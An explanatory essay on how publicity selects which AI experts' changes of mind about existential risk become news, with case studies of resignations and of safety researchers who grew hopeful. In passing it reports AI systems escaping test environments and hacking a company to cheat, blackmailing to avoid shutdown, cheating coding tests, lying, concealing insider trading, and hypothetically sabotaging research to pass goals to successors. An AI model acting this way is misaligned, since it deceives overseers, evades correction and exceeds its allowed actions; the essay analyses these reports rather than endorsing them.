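# Which experts' changes of mind about AI risk become news, and how to correct for the selection

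## What a publicized change of mind is, and what stands between it and the reader

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from humans, and some of them have changed their minds. An expert shifts toward concern when they come to see an AI catastrophe as more likely or nearer, and toward optimism when they come to see it as less likely or further off. Both kinds of shift have happened in recent years, but the public hears about only some of them. People who can't judge the technical arguments may reasonably look at which way experts are moving instead, so it matters which shifts they hear about.

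Suppose a reader remembers several famous experts who grew worried about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, but can't name any who grew calmer. She concludes that experts are becoming more worried.

That follows only if a shift toward optimism was about as likely to reach her as a shift toward concern, the cases she remembers are real changes of mind, and she counts each person once.

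The publicity rate of a given kind of shift is the chance that an observer hears about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 experts became more worried and 100 became calmer, and that the publicity rate is 6% for the worried and 0.5% for the calm. On average, the observer would hear about six of the worried experts, and there is a 61% chance that she would hear about none of the calm ones. In that case, her memories would be the same as they are now, even though the experts were evenly split. They would also be the same if the two rates were equal and nearly everyone who changed their mind had become more worried, so she can't tell from memory alone which is true.

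### What the experts are arguing about

Much of the recent argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when it guesses each next piece of vast quantities of human-written text and the training software adjusts its internal numbers to make similar guesses better. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, some procedure grades the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high grade more common. AlphaGo Zero, an older example of reinforcement learning in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system what people care about.

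Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that pretraining on human data yields a model that understands human values "fairly innately". Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, worries about reinforcement learning. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports his warning that it encourages models to maximize rewards, which in theory could motivate them to undermine human control and hide what they are doing. Informed people can find grounds for hope or alarm in the same technology, so there is no reason to assume that their changes of mind all go one way.

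P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, with Christiano at 46%. It also cautions that "doom" can mean extinction to one speaker and permanent disempowerment to another.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version, the median fell in the 40–60% band. The changed wording and the two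 years in between probably explain some of the gap, but so does the audience's choice to attend. Experts who volunteer a number to a journalist are also, in a way, self-selected.

### Where cases drop out

For a reader to hear about a change of mind, an expert has to change their view and announce it, an outlet has to report the announcement, and the report has to spread. There is some reason to think that the direction of the change affects each of these four stages, though some of the reasons are stronger than others.

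Experts often change their minds too slowly for anyone to notice, sometimes including themselves. *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, a list on an online forum, reports slightly shorter timelines (an earlier expected date for powerful AI) and more confidence that progress will be gradual, with no radical change overall. Nobody could date a shift like that, and hope may be especially likely to develop this way. One reason for hope in Transformer's account is that new models have come in small steps, which gives researchers the chance to fix things as they go. A long run of manageable releases becomes reassuring on no particular day, whereas an alarming incident has a date. But worry can build slowly too. The shorter timelines on the forum list came mostly from trends that continued.

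The asymmetry is easiest to see in what people announce. A resignation is a dated event, often with a public statement, while staying in the same job with fewer worries is not an event at all. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in September 2026, he posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A colleague who agreed with him stayed, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. So people can hold the belief without resigning, and a resignation doesn't show when the belief began. *Concrete reasons for hope about AI*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee, said that work on making models helpful, harmless and honest was going better than expected. The employee kept the job, and the post was the only event. People who come to think AI less important may also stop talking about it. Stefan Schubert, in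 a comment on the forum LessWrong, observed that those who see less upside and less downside in AI take less part in the debate, and called this "a selection effect hiding those people".

The announcing stage doesn't always favor concern. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job out of optimism, because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Employers also give worried employees a reason to keep quiet that calm ones don't have. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

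*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) proposed twelve factors that affect which events become news. The one that fits the resignation case is that an event makes the news more easily if it unfolds between two issues of the paper. A newspaper will report a dam's inauguration but not its construction, for example. Galtung and Ruge argued that bad events tend to fit this schedule better, since a house takes far longer to build than to burn down. They offered this as a hypothesis, and also described how the preference for bad news might reverse. Bad news is surprising only where people take progress for granted, and when an important person is in steady decline, the slightest improvement gets more than its share of coverage. Similarly, if the public comes to expect AI experts to be frightened, a calm expert may become more newsworthy.

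News outlets also have a good reason to prefer warnings. Galtung (2020), looking back on the old paper, compared a radio flash about a boulder around the next bend with one about a curvy but smooth road. The driver needs the boulder report more. But a driver who counted radio flashes to estimate how many roads have boulders would guess too high, and the reader with her list of worried experts is making much the same mistake.

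The warnings then spread, and even similar ones vary enormously in reach (the number of people a post or report gets to). Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Mint puts it above 125 million. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. All three posts are warnings, so their direction can't explain the differences in reach.

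Lichtenberg attributes this to timing. By September 2026, polls put opposition to a local data center at 71% or higher, and he argues that a public already angry at the industry is quick to share a warning. If he is right, reassurance has no comparable audience, but his evidence is little more than the order of events. He also cites the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a hundred million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

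Modest preferences compound when selection repeats at every link between the event and the reader, as Galtung and Ruge expected it to. Suppose shifts toward optimism get through each of three stages (announcing, reporting and spreading) at two-thirds the rate of shifts toward concern. They then reach the reader at about 30% of the rate for shifts toward concern, although no single employee, editor or user has shown much of a preference. A correction needs only the overall publicity rates, so it doesn't have to identify which stage caused the difference.

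### Stories that resemble a change of mind

Even a story that reaches readers may not contain a change of mind. In autumn 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made news by putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%. IBTimes UK added in the headline of *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* that he had stopped saving for retirement, which sounds recent. According to that article and Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*, he had stopped about a decade earlier, and he has worked on alignment for longer than that. A warning from someone who was already worried may be correct and important, but it isn't evidence of how experts' views are changing.

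Readers can also mistake an optimistic statement for a shift toward optimism. Sara Hooker, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed extinction as a credible risk in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, but she reported no change of view, so she doesn't belong in a count of such shifts. Readers can avoid this mistake by comparing a statement with an earlier one by the same person.

That isn't always enough. When Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", the summary above *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) described him as "now" seeing a meaningful risk, while the article itself called him "a longstanding believer". Both may be right, because the new part could be how soon he expects it, "in the very near term".

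Changes in expected dates cause the most confusion here. Suppose an expert thinks that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whenever it comes, carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If she raises her estimate of the chance that it arrives within ten years from 25% to 75%, her p(doom) for those ten years triples from 5% to 15%, even though she is no more convinced that AI will end badly. She has shifted toward concern in the sense that the danger seems nearer, but a reader who wants to know whether experts are finding AI more dangerous should count her separately. An expert who has only changed the expected arrival date of some capability, and hasn't mentioned catastrophe, shouldn't be included in either count.

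Large changes of this last kind do happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which surveyed researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. This thirteen-year shift doesn't show whether anyone's opinion of the danger changed. Christiano's statement in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is also about timing. He sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

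He had already made several public appearances that autumn before the podcast. His September statement led to the Mint and Semafor stories. In November he gave three lectures in one week in Toronto. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), a Newsweek article, drew on those lectures and links to another Newsweek story from the same series. The podcast followed four days later. A reader who saw all five items might think alarm was spreading quickly through the field, when all five were about the same man.

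A repeat interview can contain a real update if the person gives a different answer to the same question, but often the question has changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also putting the existential threat at "more than 50%" in April 2024, with no time frame. Late in 2024 he said 10% to 20% within three decades. The Irish Examiner reported this as a shift toward concern, under the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, which fits if the earlier estimate is the 10%, but it is a shift toward optimism from what he had said that April.

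## Shifts toward concern and how they became news

Four people who gave warnings when they left AI companies have become the standard examples of insiders growing afraid. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in February and September 2026. Only Hinton and Coxon clearly reported a change of mind.

Hinton is the clearest case because he publicly stated both his old view and his new one. His work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, and he won a Nobel Prize after leaving Google. According to Lichtenberg, he told the New York Times when he left that he had believed general AI (a system that matches people at most tasks) was decades away and that he was now revising that estimate down.

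The change was mostly about timing, though. Lichtenberg also links Hinton's departure to a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, but the Irish Examiner treated that range as news at the end of 2024, so Hinton may have given it only after he left. Hinton belongs in the count because he came to see the danger as nearer. Lichtenberg's account of the interview doesn't show whether he also came to think that general AI, once it exists, is more likely to go wrong. His warning appeared in a newspaper, so there is no view count to compare with the later ones.

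Leike had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for working out how to control superintelligence. In his resignation post he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This was a complaint about his employer, and a person can think that alignment is solvable and also that his company isn't putting in the work. Leike seems to have thought both, since by his own later account he had been optimistic about alignment for years. Anyone who had assumed that OpenAI was being careful still had reason to raise their estimate of the risk, because a well-placed insider disagreed. But the post doesn't establish that Leike's own estimate had changed.

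Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the same month, and Lichtenberg lists his exit with the others because it came amid disputes over safety. A resignation amid a dispute is even weaker evidence of what someone used to believe.

Sharma worked on Anthropic's safeguards team. On 9 February 2026, he posted a letter he had written to his colleagues, which included the line "the world is in peril", and announced that he planned to take a poetry degree (Pring, 2026, *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”*). The line that made the headlines doesn't show whether he had thought the same a year earlier. He already had a job in AI safety, and people seldom take those without some worry. He may well have become more worried at Anthropic, or he may have held the same view throughout and tired of the work. The right entry for him is "unknown", because counting him as a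 convert would be a guess.

### What Coxon changed his mind about

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and published a seven-post thread. In its most famous sentence, he claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

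Coxon was reporting what other people believe. He didn't say they had come to believe it recently, and he didn't present it as a secret. In a TIME interview, which also ran in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he pointed out that the chief executives of both companies had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction. So the thread alone doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

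His interviews are more informative. He was already worried about AI before he quit Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped form his fear of rogue AI. At OpenAI he worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he stayed.

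By September he no longer expected anyone to slow AI development in time. When TIME asked what he had seen, he gave two conclusions, "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and "they're not under control", and said there had been no single breakthrough. AI systems had advanced in mathematics much faster than he expected. Then in July OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and an AI escaping human control began to seem plausible to him. He had joined Anthropic for its safety work, the Wall Street Journal reported in an article that To Vima carried, but he came away thinking that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together.

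Coxon's shift toward concern differs in kind from Leike's complaint, because Coxon thinks well of the employer he left. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't believe it was cutting corners. He fears what competition will do to even a careful company. He also made clear to CBS News that he doesn't think today's models could kill everyone (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*).

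One remark Coxon made to TIME makes the size of his shift harder to judge. Asked whether he regretted his earlier work, he said "definitely", and added that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that things may well go wrong. Suppose someone has thought for years that there is a 20% chance of disaster and one day starts losing sleep over it. He may quit his job, and he may be right to, but his estimate is still 20%, so it would be a mistake to count him as new evidence about the danger. Coxon's account suggests that both his estimate and his feelings changed, and he may not know himself how much each did.

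The coverage also reported an escalation that probably didn't happen. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All* says that Coxon "tightened the clock" in interviews after the thread, citing his comment to the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of next year. But the Journal had its exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. The two deadlines also concern different events, since AI could get out of control well before it killed anyone.

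In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. To Vima reports that Coxon had signed what appears to be the same letter. Someone who counts worried insiders by adding up news stories would count him in July and again in September.

### What the view counts can tell us

Reports of Coxon's reach differ mainly because the view count kept rising. TIME reported more than 90 million views in under 24 hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million on 9 September, Fortune (2026) over 150 million on 10 September, and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) 169 million on 13 September. Lichtenberg's "100 million within days" is correct, though on the low side for the day he published it.

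His other two figures have less support. He gives Leike 6.1 million views. paddo puts Coxon's total at 28 times Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike, but paddo wrote three days after Lichtenberg and may have borrowed the number. Lichtenberg is the only source for Sharma's roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, and according to a note at the end of his article, Fortune journalists used generative AI for research and an editor verified the result. Even if the Sharma figure is off by half, Coxon still had far more views. About 48 hours after each posted, Coxon had at least 100 times as many views as Sharma, and possibly 150 times.

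These are views, and X counts one each time it displays a post. One person can therefore account for several views, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read the post. Lichtenberg treats views as accounts when he writes of "over 100 million accounts".

Gaps this large don't reflect expertise. Leike, who got a small fraction of Coxon's views, had co-led a team working on this problem. Two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted both men, and by any ordinary standard of expertise Pachocki's opinion should count for more. The July letter had over a thousand signatures, but Lichtenberg lists it among the episodes that came nowhere near Coxon's effect.

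Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's thread spread so much further because public anger over data centers had primed the audience. His own dates don't fit this explanation well. He says that the polls turned in February and March 2026, almost exactly when Sharma resigned, and that there was hardly any backlash in May 2024, when Leike resigned. If his explanation were right, Sharma's resignation should have drawn at least as much attention as Leike's. It seems to have drawn less, although Leike's total may have had two years to accumulate and Sharma's two days.

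Coxon also thinks it was "a question of timing", but he points to the recent run of AI systems escaping from their test environments. He also sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community before going public, and Hindustan Times reports that they quickly amplified his statements. Critics of the warning see this as a coordinated campaign, but it could just as well be ordinary prudence before a public resignation.

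The wording probably mattered too. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all, which readers can understand without any background, while Leike wrote about safety culture and shiny products. Lichtenberg overstates the similarity by calling Leike's post "nearly identical". Another popular detail, that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, can't explain the early spread. He told Axios about the shares the day after he posted, when the post had already passed 115 million views.

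There is only one enormous case and a few small ones, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Most of the factors have no bearing on whether Coxon is right. The escapes are an exception, because they helped the warning spread and are also evidence for part of it. A reader should therefore look at the escapes directly instead of inferring them from the view count.

### How repetition makes a claim seem plausible

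Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade explains how a claim can become more widely believed after that first burst. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone states a fear in public, people who hear it can imagine it more easily and repeat it, and each repetition makes it easier for others to imagine.

A hypothetical reader sees Coxon's thread on a Tuesday night and has no means of judging it. On Wednesday she learns that one of his former colleagues agrees. By Thursday Senator Ted Cruz has called the risk "scary as hell". At the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees. She has now seen the claim four times, and it feels much better supported than it did on Tuesday, though nothing in this process depends on whether the fear is accurate. Some of her added confidence is justified,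 because the colleague and Amodei know things that she doesn't, but Cruz was reacting to the same thread she read.

Lichtenberg pairs this with a related idea, the information cascade, which shows that copying others can be rational and still mislead a crowd. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people decide in turn whether to believe it. Each has some private evidence, which points the right way two times in three, and each can see what the earlier people decided but not why. If the first two both believe the claim, the third should believe it even when her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, since the third person's decision revealed nothing about her evidence. A million people can end up agreeing on the basis of two people's evidence, and with these numbers they would all be wrong one time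 in five.

The value of an endorsement therefore depends on whether the person had evidence of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, clearly did. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. This was news to the public, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* called it a "revelation". But Hubinger didn't say that his estimate had risen, so his reply is good evidence that worry is common among people who know the systems but no evidence that it is growing.

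Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", is a less independent witness than he appears. Lichtenberg describes him as an Anthropic safety researcher. Hindustan Times reports that he had left in late August, and that he and Coxon were once on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His agreement with Coxon is therefore less surprising than a stranger's would be, though that doesn't make him wrong. Colleagues who thought the thread exaggerated also had less reason to post about it, so the replies aren't a random sample of Anthropic's staff.

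It's hard to tell how much all of this moved the public. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and a journalist's comment that attitudes had changed as much in one week as in a year. The chart is dated 9 September, one day after Coxon's thread, so it can hardly have captured much of the reaction. Franzen adds that a think tank has criticized the firm's earlier AI polling for leading questions. His own article shows that calm pieces do get published during an alarm, although he is a journalist and doesn't claim to have changed his mind.

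### The alarm of autumn 2026

There is also good reason to think that worry did grow that autumn, at least among people who were already worried. In November Mother Jones collected recent statements from prominent figures in AI safety. Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has changed his dates before, had returned to predicting that AI would begin to improve itself explosively in 2027.

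According to Mother Jones, the most extreme fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. This shift toward concern is again chiefly a shift in timing. Cotra's most frightening prediction is that if AI first speeds up its own development in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She may have thought so for years, but her view of how soon the loop could run looks new. The magazine also notes that Christiano's six months is an outlier, and that most people in this community still expect such extreme risks in a few years.

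The new alarm did have evidence behind it. On 5 November METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development at the company, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. If that is right, and if the help keeps growing as the models improve, AI milestones that looked distant will arrive sooner.

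But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Christiano's alarm can't have started with METR's report, since he was already warning about the very near term in September.

The evidence from Christiano, Cotra and the METR report overlaps a good deal, because Cotra works for METR and is married to Christiano. Two people who discuss a question at home every day tend to change their minds together, so the second change is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. Mother Jones calls the people who worry about such risks "a small world", and a few dozen of them could become alarmed within weeks by talking to one another about one report. It would take surveys to show whether AI researchers at large moved in the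 same direction.

This is why former sceptics would be more informative. Someone outside that circle who was unpersuaded for years and then became concerned has presumably met an argument or event strong enough to overcome their doubts. Mother Jones says that some industry watchers who were once more sceptical "have partially changed tune", but it doesn't name or quote any of them, so a careful count can't include them.

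Noah Smith, an economics commentator, fits the description, though he isn't an AI expert and he wrote early in 2026, well before the autumn. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says he has "gotten a lot more worried" about catastrophic AI risk since 2023, when he argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. He now says he missed that computer code is also a language, and that models have learned to write it and use it to act on their own. If AI comes to write the software in every tractor and food-processing plant, he reasons, it could starve people by stopping the machines. He remains fairly relaxed about robots exterminating humanity, because he thinks AI will need human hands for years.

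Few of the famous cases are as informative as this one. Smith says what he used to think, which step was wrong and what he thinks now, so a reader can check the reasoning without having to trust him. A few days earlier he had published an unusually gloomy post, and readers wrote to ask what had changed his mind. He says the simple answer was that his rabbit was sick and he was in a bad mood. He had in fact become more worried since 2023, but the gloom readers noticed was mostly due to the rabbit's illness. Anyone who classifies experts by the tone of their latest article will regularly have trouble telling a bad mood from a change of mind.

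Experts can really be growing more worried while news coverage exaggerates the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 experts became more worried in the autumn and 10 became calmer, and that each change toward worry had a 20% chance of being publicized and each change toward calm a 5% chance. On average, the public would hear of 6 worried experts and 0.5 calmer ones, a ratio of 12 to 1, when the actual ratio was 3 to 1. Someone who relied on the publicized cases would be right that experts were moving toward concern but would overstate the imbalance by a factor of four.

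A wave can also change the publicity rate. After Coxon, reporters had a story that any worried insider would fit, and the rate for shifts toward concern very likely rose. If 20 experts become more worried in spring, when the rate is 5%, and another 20 in autumn, when it is 25%, the public hears of one and then of five. Shifts toward concern seem to have increased fivefold, though the same number occurred in each season. Benton's departure may be a small example. He left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon did, with a similar fear, and Hindustan Times covered him in a profile of Coxon.

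## Safety researchers who became more hopeful after seeing language models

Several people who worked on AI safety became more hopeful during 2025 and said so around the end of that year, months before Coxon resigned. David Dalrymple reported the largest fall in his estimate of the danger. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job because he thought current methods would be enough. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, published the most detailed evidence. All three had seen language models behave better than they had feared.

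### What a model learns from reading

Dalrymple spent years planning for AI that nobody could trust. He ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He explained in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the idea was to treat a powerful AI like uranium. Engineers would seal it in a containment system and let out only software that came with a mathematical proof of its correctness.

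Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. He still called the 5–8% "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce" in a forum dialogue that month, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (davidad is the name he uses online).

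In 2012 Dalrymple wasn't worried about AI, because he thought that minds naturally tend toward something like wisdom as they grow more sophisticated. He became a pessimist after AlphaGo, a game-playing program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he realized that a machine could be brilliant at strategy with no goal except winning. Language models have brought him most of the way back to his original view. He may have needed less evidence for this than a lifelong pessimist would, since he already had a theory that predicted good news.

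Dalrymple's argument depends on the order in which a model learns things. A game-playing program like AlphaZero pursues a goal from the start of training and never encounters human values. A language model starts with pretraining on human writing. He thinks that by the time reinforcement learning begins, the model already has a fairly good understanding of what people mean by being good and wise, because so much of what people write depends on those ideas.

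He pictures good values as a basin in which a system that starts anywhere will roll toward the bottom as it reflects and improves. He considers it almost impossible to get a system into the basin with rewards alone, because developers would have to specify an enormous amount of information about what people value. Pretraining supplies that information without developers having to specify it, and they can then point to it in ordinary language. Anthropic does this with its constitution, a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. As Transformer notes, written principles can only guide a model that already understands words like "harmless".

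The weak step in this argument is from understanding values to acting on them. A fraudster may understand honesty perfectly well. Dalrymple accepts that a system could in principle have strategic ability without morality, so his case rests on how models actually behave. His evidence comes mostly from talking to them, for more than a thousand hours by his own account. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he has privately asked whether each new model since GPT-2 was getting wise, and his answer was no until Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He admits that other people can't check this, calling his evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence".

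Gabriel Alfour, who debated davidad in *Dialogue*, gave a reason to distrust this kind of evidence even when it is your own. People adapt to whatever they spend time with, and a model's answers depend heavily on who is asking. Those who can't get anything sensible out of a model stop using it. If Alfour is right, the people with a thousand hours of experience are mostly those who got on well with the models, so their good impressions are also a selected sample.

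Alfour also complained that models regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive their users, but compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam. This comparison is reassuring if the mistakes become rarer with practice, but by Dalrymple's own account they haven't done so steadily, because he considered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction.

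By July 2026 his p(doom) was "less than five percent". The podcast's introduction puts it at 70-something percent in 2022, whereas Transformer gives a starting figure of 40–50%. Both could be right if the estimate fell in stages. But Fable 5, an Anthropic model, generated the introduction, so its 2022 figure is less trustworthy than Transformer's numbers.

The definition of doom matters more than the starting point. Dalrymple told the podcast that biological humans will inevitably lose power to AI gradually, and that this isn't necessarily bad. If a permanent loss of human power counts as a catastrophe, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, his p(doom) would have to be much higher than 5%. If he has also become more comfortable with that outcome, part of the fall in his p(doom) could be a change in what he wants for the future. The rest would still be a shift toward optimism about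 how AI systems behave.

### The chance to fail and try again

Garriga-Alonso became more hopeful, but he never gave a number, so we can't tell by how much. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay on his personal blog, he wrote that he was "fairly convinced, more and more so over time" that models do what their developers intend.

The title makes him sound more complacent than he is. He still wants developers to take all the obvious precautions and watch for warning signs, and he told Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that things would be terrible if everyone working on the problem quit. He thinks the current amount of work is enough, and he would rather people worked on factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and the danger that somebody uses AI to seize absolute power.

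Several experiments had surprised Garriga-Alonso. In one, Apollo Research had a model play a stock trader who receives a tip about an unannounced merger while its managers stress how much depends on it. The model traded on the tip, which is illegal, and hid the reason. Many people took this as a sign of dangerous deception, but Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had guessed what its managers wanted. He points out that the behaviour nearly vanished when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it.

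His reading is plausible, but even if it is right, the model will still commit a crime and cover it up when its bosses seem likely to be pleased. Clear instructions don't always prevent bad behavior either. According to Anthropic's documentation, which a reader of the essay cited, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even though the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

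Cundy and Gleave produced another surprise. They built a lie detector from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing the detector. Safety researchers generally expect this to go wrong, because the easiest way for a model to pass may be to fool the detector. But lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working even though Cundy and Gleave never updated it. "Surely it can't be this easy?!" Garriga-Alonso wrote. He also acknowledged a less encouraging result from FAR.AI, his former employer, which found that without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to trick into breaking their rules. He called the overall picture "basically a wash".

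These findings matter so much to Garriga-Alonso because he doesn't expect any new model to be far enough ahead to overpower everyone else immediately. The older fear was that the first sufficiently powerful AI would do so, and that its developers would therefore have to get its values right on the first attempt. His reasons are that models are very expensive to build, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. If that continues, developers can make mistakes, study them and do better next time, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. They can also practise. Some researchers deliberately create misbehaving models, called model organisms, and test remedies on them.

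Developers can also use each aligned model to help supervise the next. Hubinger calls this the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, but he sees a way it could fail without a dramatic takeover. A misaligned model doing AI research could quietly sabotage the work and pass its goals to its successor. Developers would then believe they had succeeded and trust the successor with more.

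As an invented example, if each of ten successive models has a 95% chance of passing on good values, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60%. But if developers catch and repair four out of five failures, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 90% of the time. Garriga-Alonso's hope therefore depends on developers noticing failures. He expects them to, because they will have plenty of time to examine a suspicious model with its trusted predecessor, and because probes and the model's written reasoning would probably expose it. Hubinger doubts that sabotage needs much written reasoning, since flipping the sign in one experiment might be enough.

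They also disagree about whether the steps will stay small. Hubinger expects the gap in ability between one model and the next to keep growing, partly because the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Garriga-Alonso accepts the measurements but says the models don't seem exponentially smarter to him. The gap that matters is how much harder each new model is to supervise, and neither of them has a way to measure it.

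### Misbehaviour that went down

Leike has shifted in both directions. He had been optimistic about alignment since at least 2022, but in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls "getting pretty nervous" in 2025. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, and the resulting models showed many of the problems theorists had predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would blackmail people in tests to avoid shutdown, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception.

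He wrote a memo about this for his colleagues at Anthropic. By January he thought it hadn't aged well, and he was more optimistic than he had ever been. During his nervous months the public would have known him only as a safety researcher with a long record of optimism, and it learned about the memo because he had changed his mind back. Worry may generally get more news coverage than relief, but in this case he shared his worry inside the company and wrote about his relief on a public blog. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people wrote similar memos and stayed worried.

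The evidence that reassured him comes mainly from automated auditing, which uses AI models to test other AI models. Researchers give an auditor model a scenario. The model under test might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or might face shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get it to misbehave, and a separate judge model rates the behavior in the transcript.

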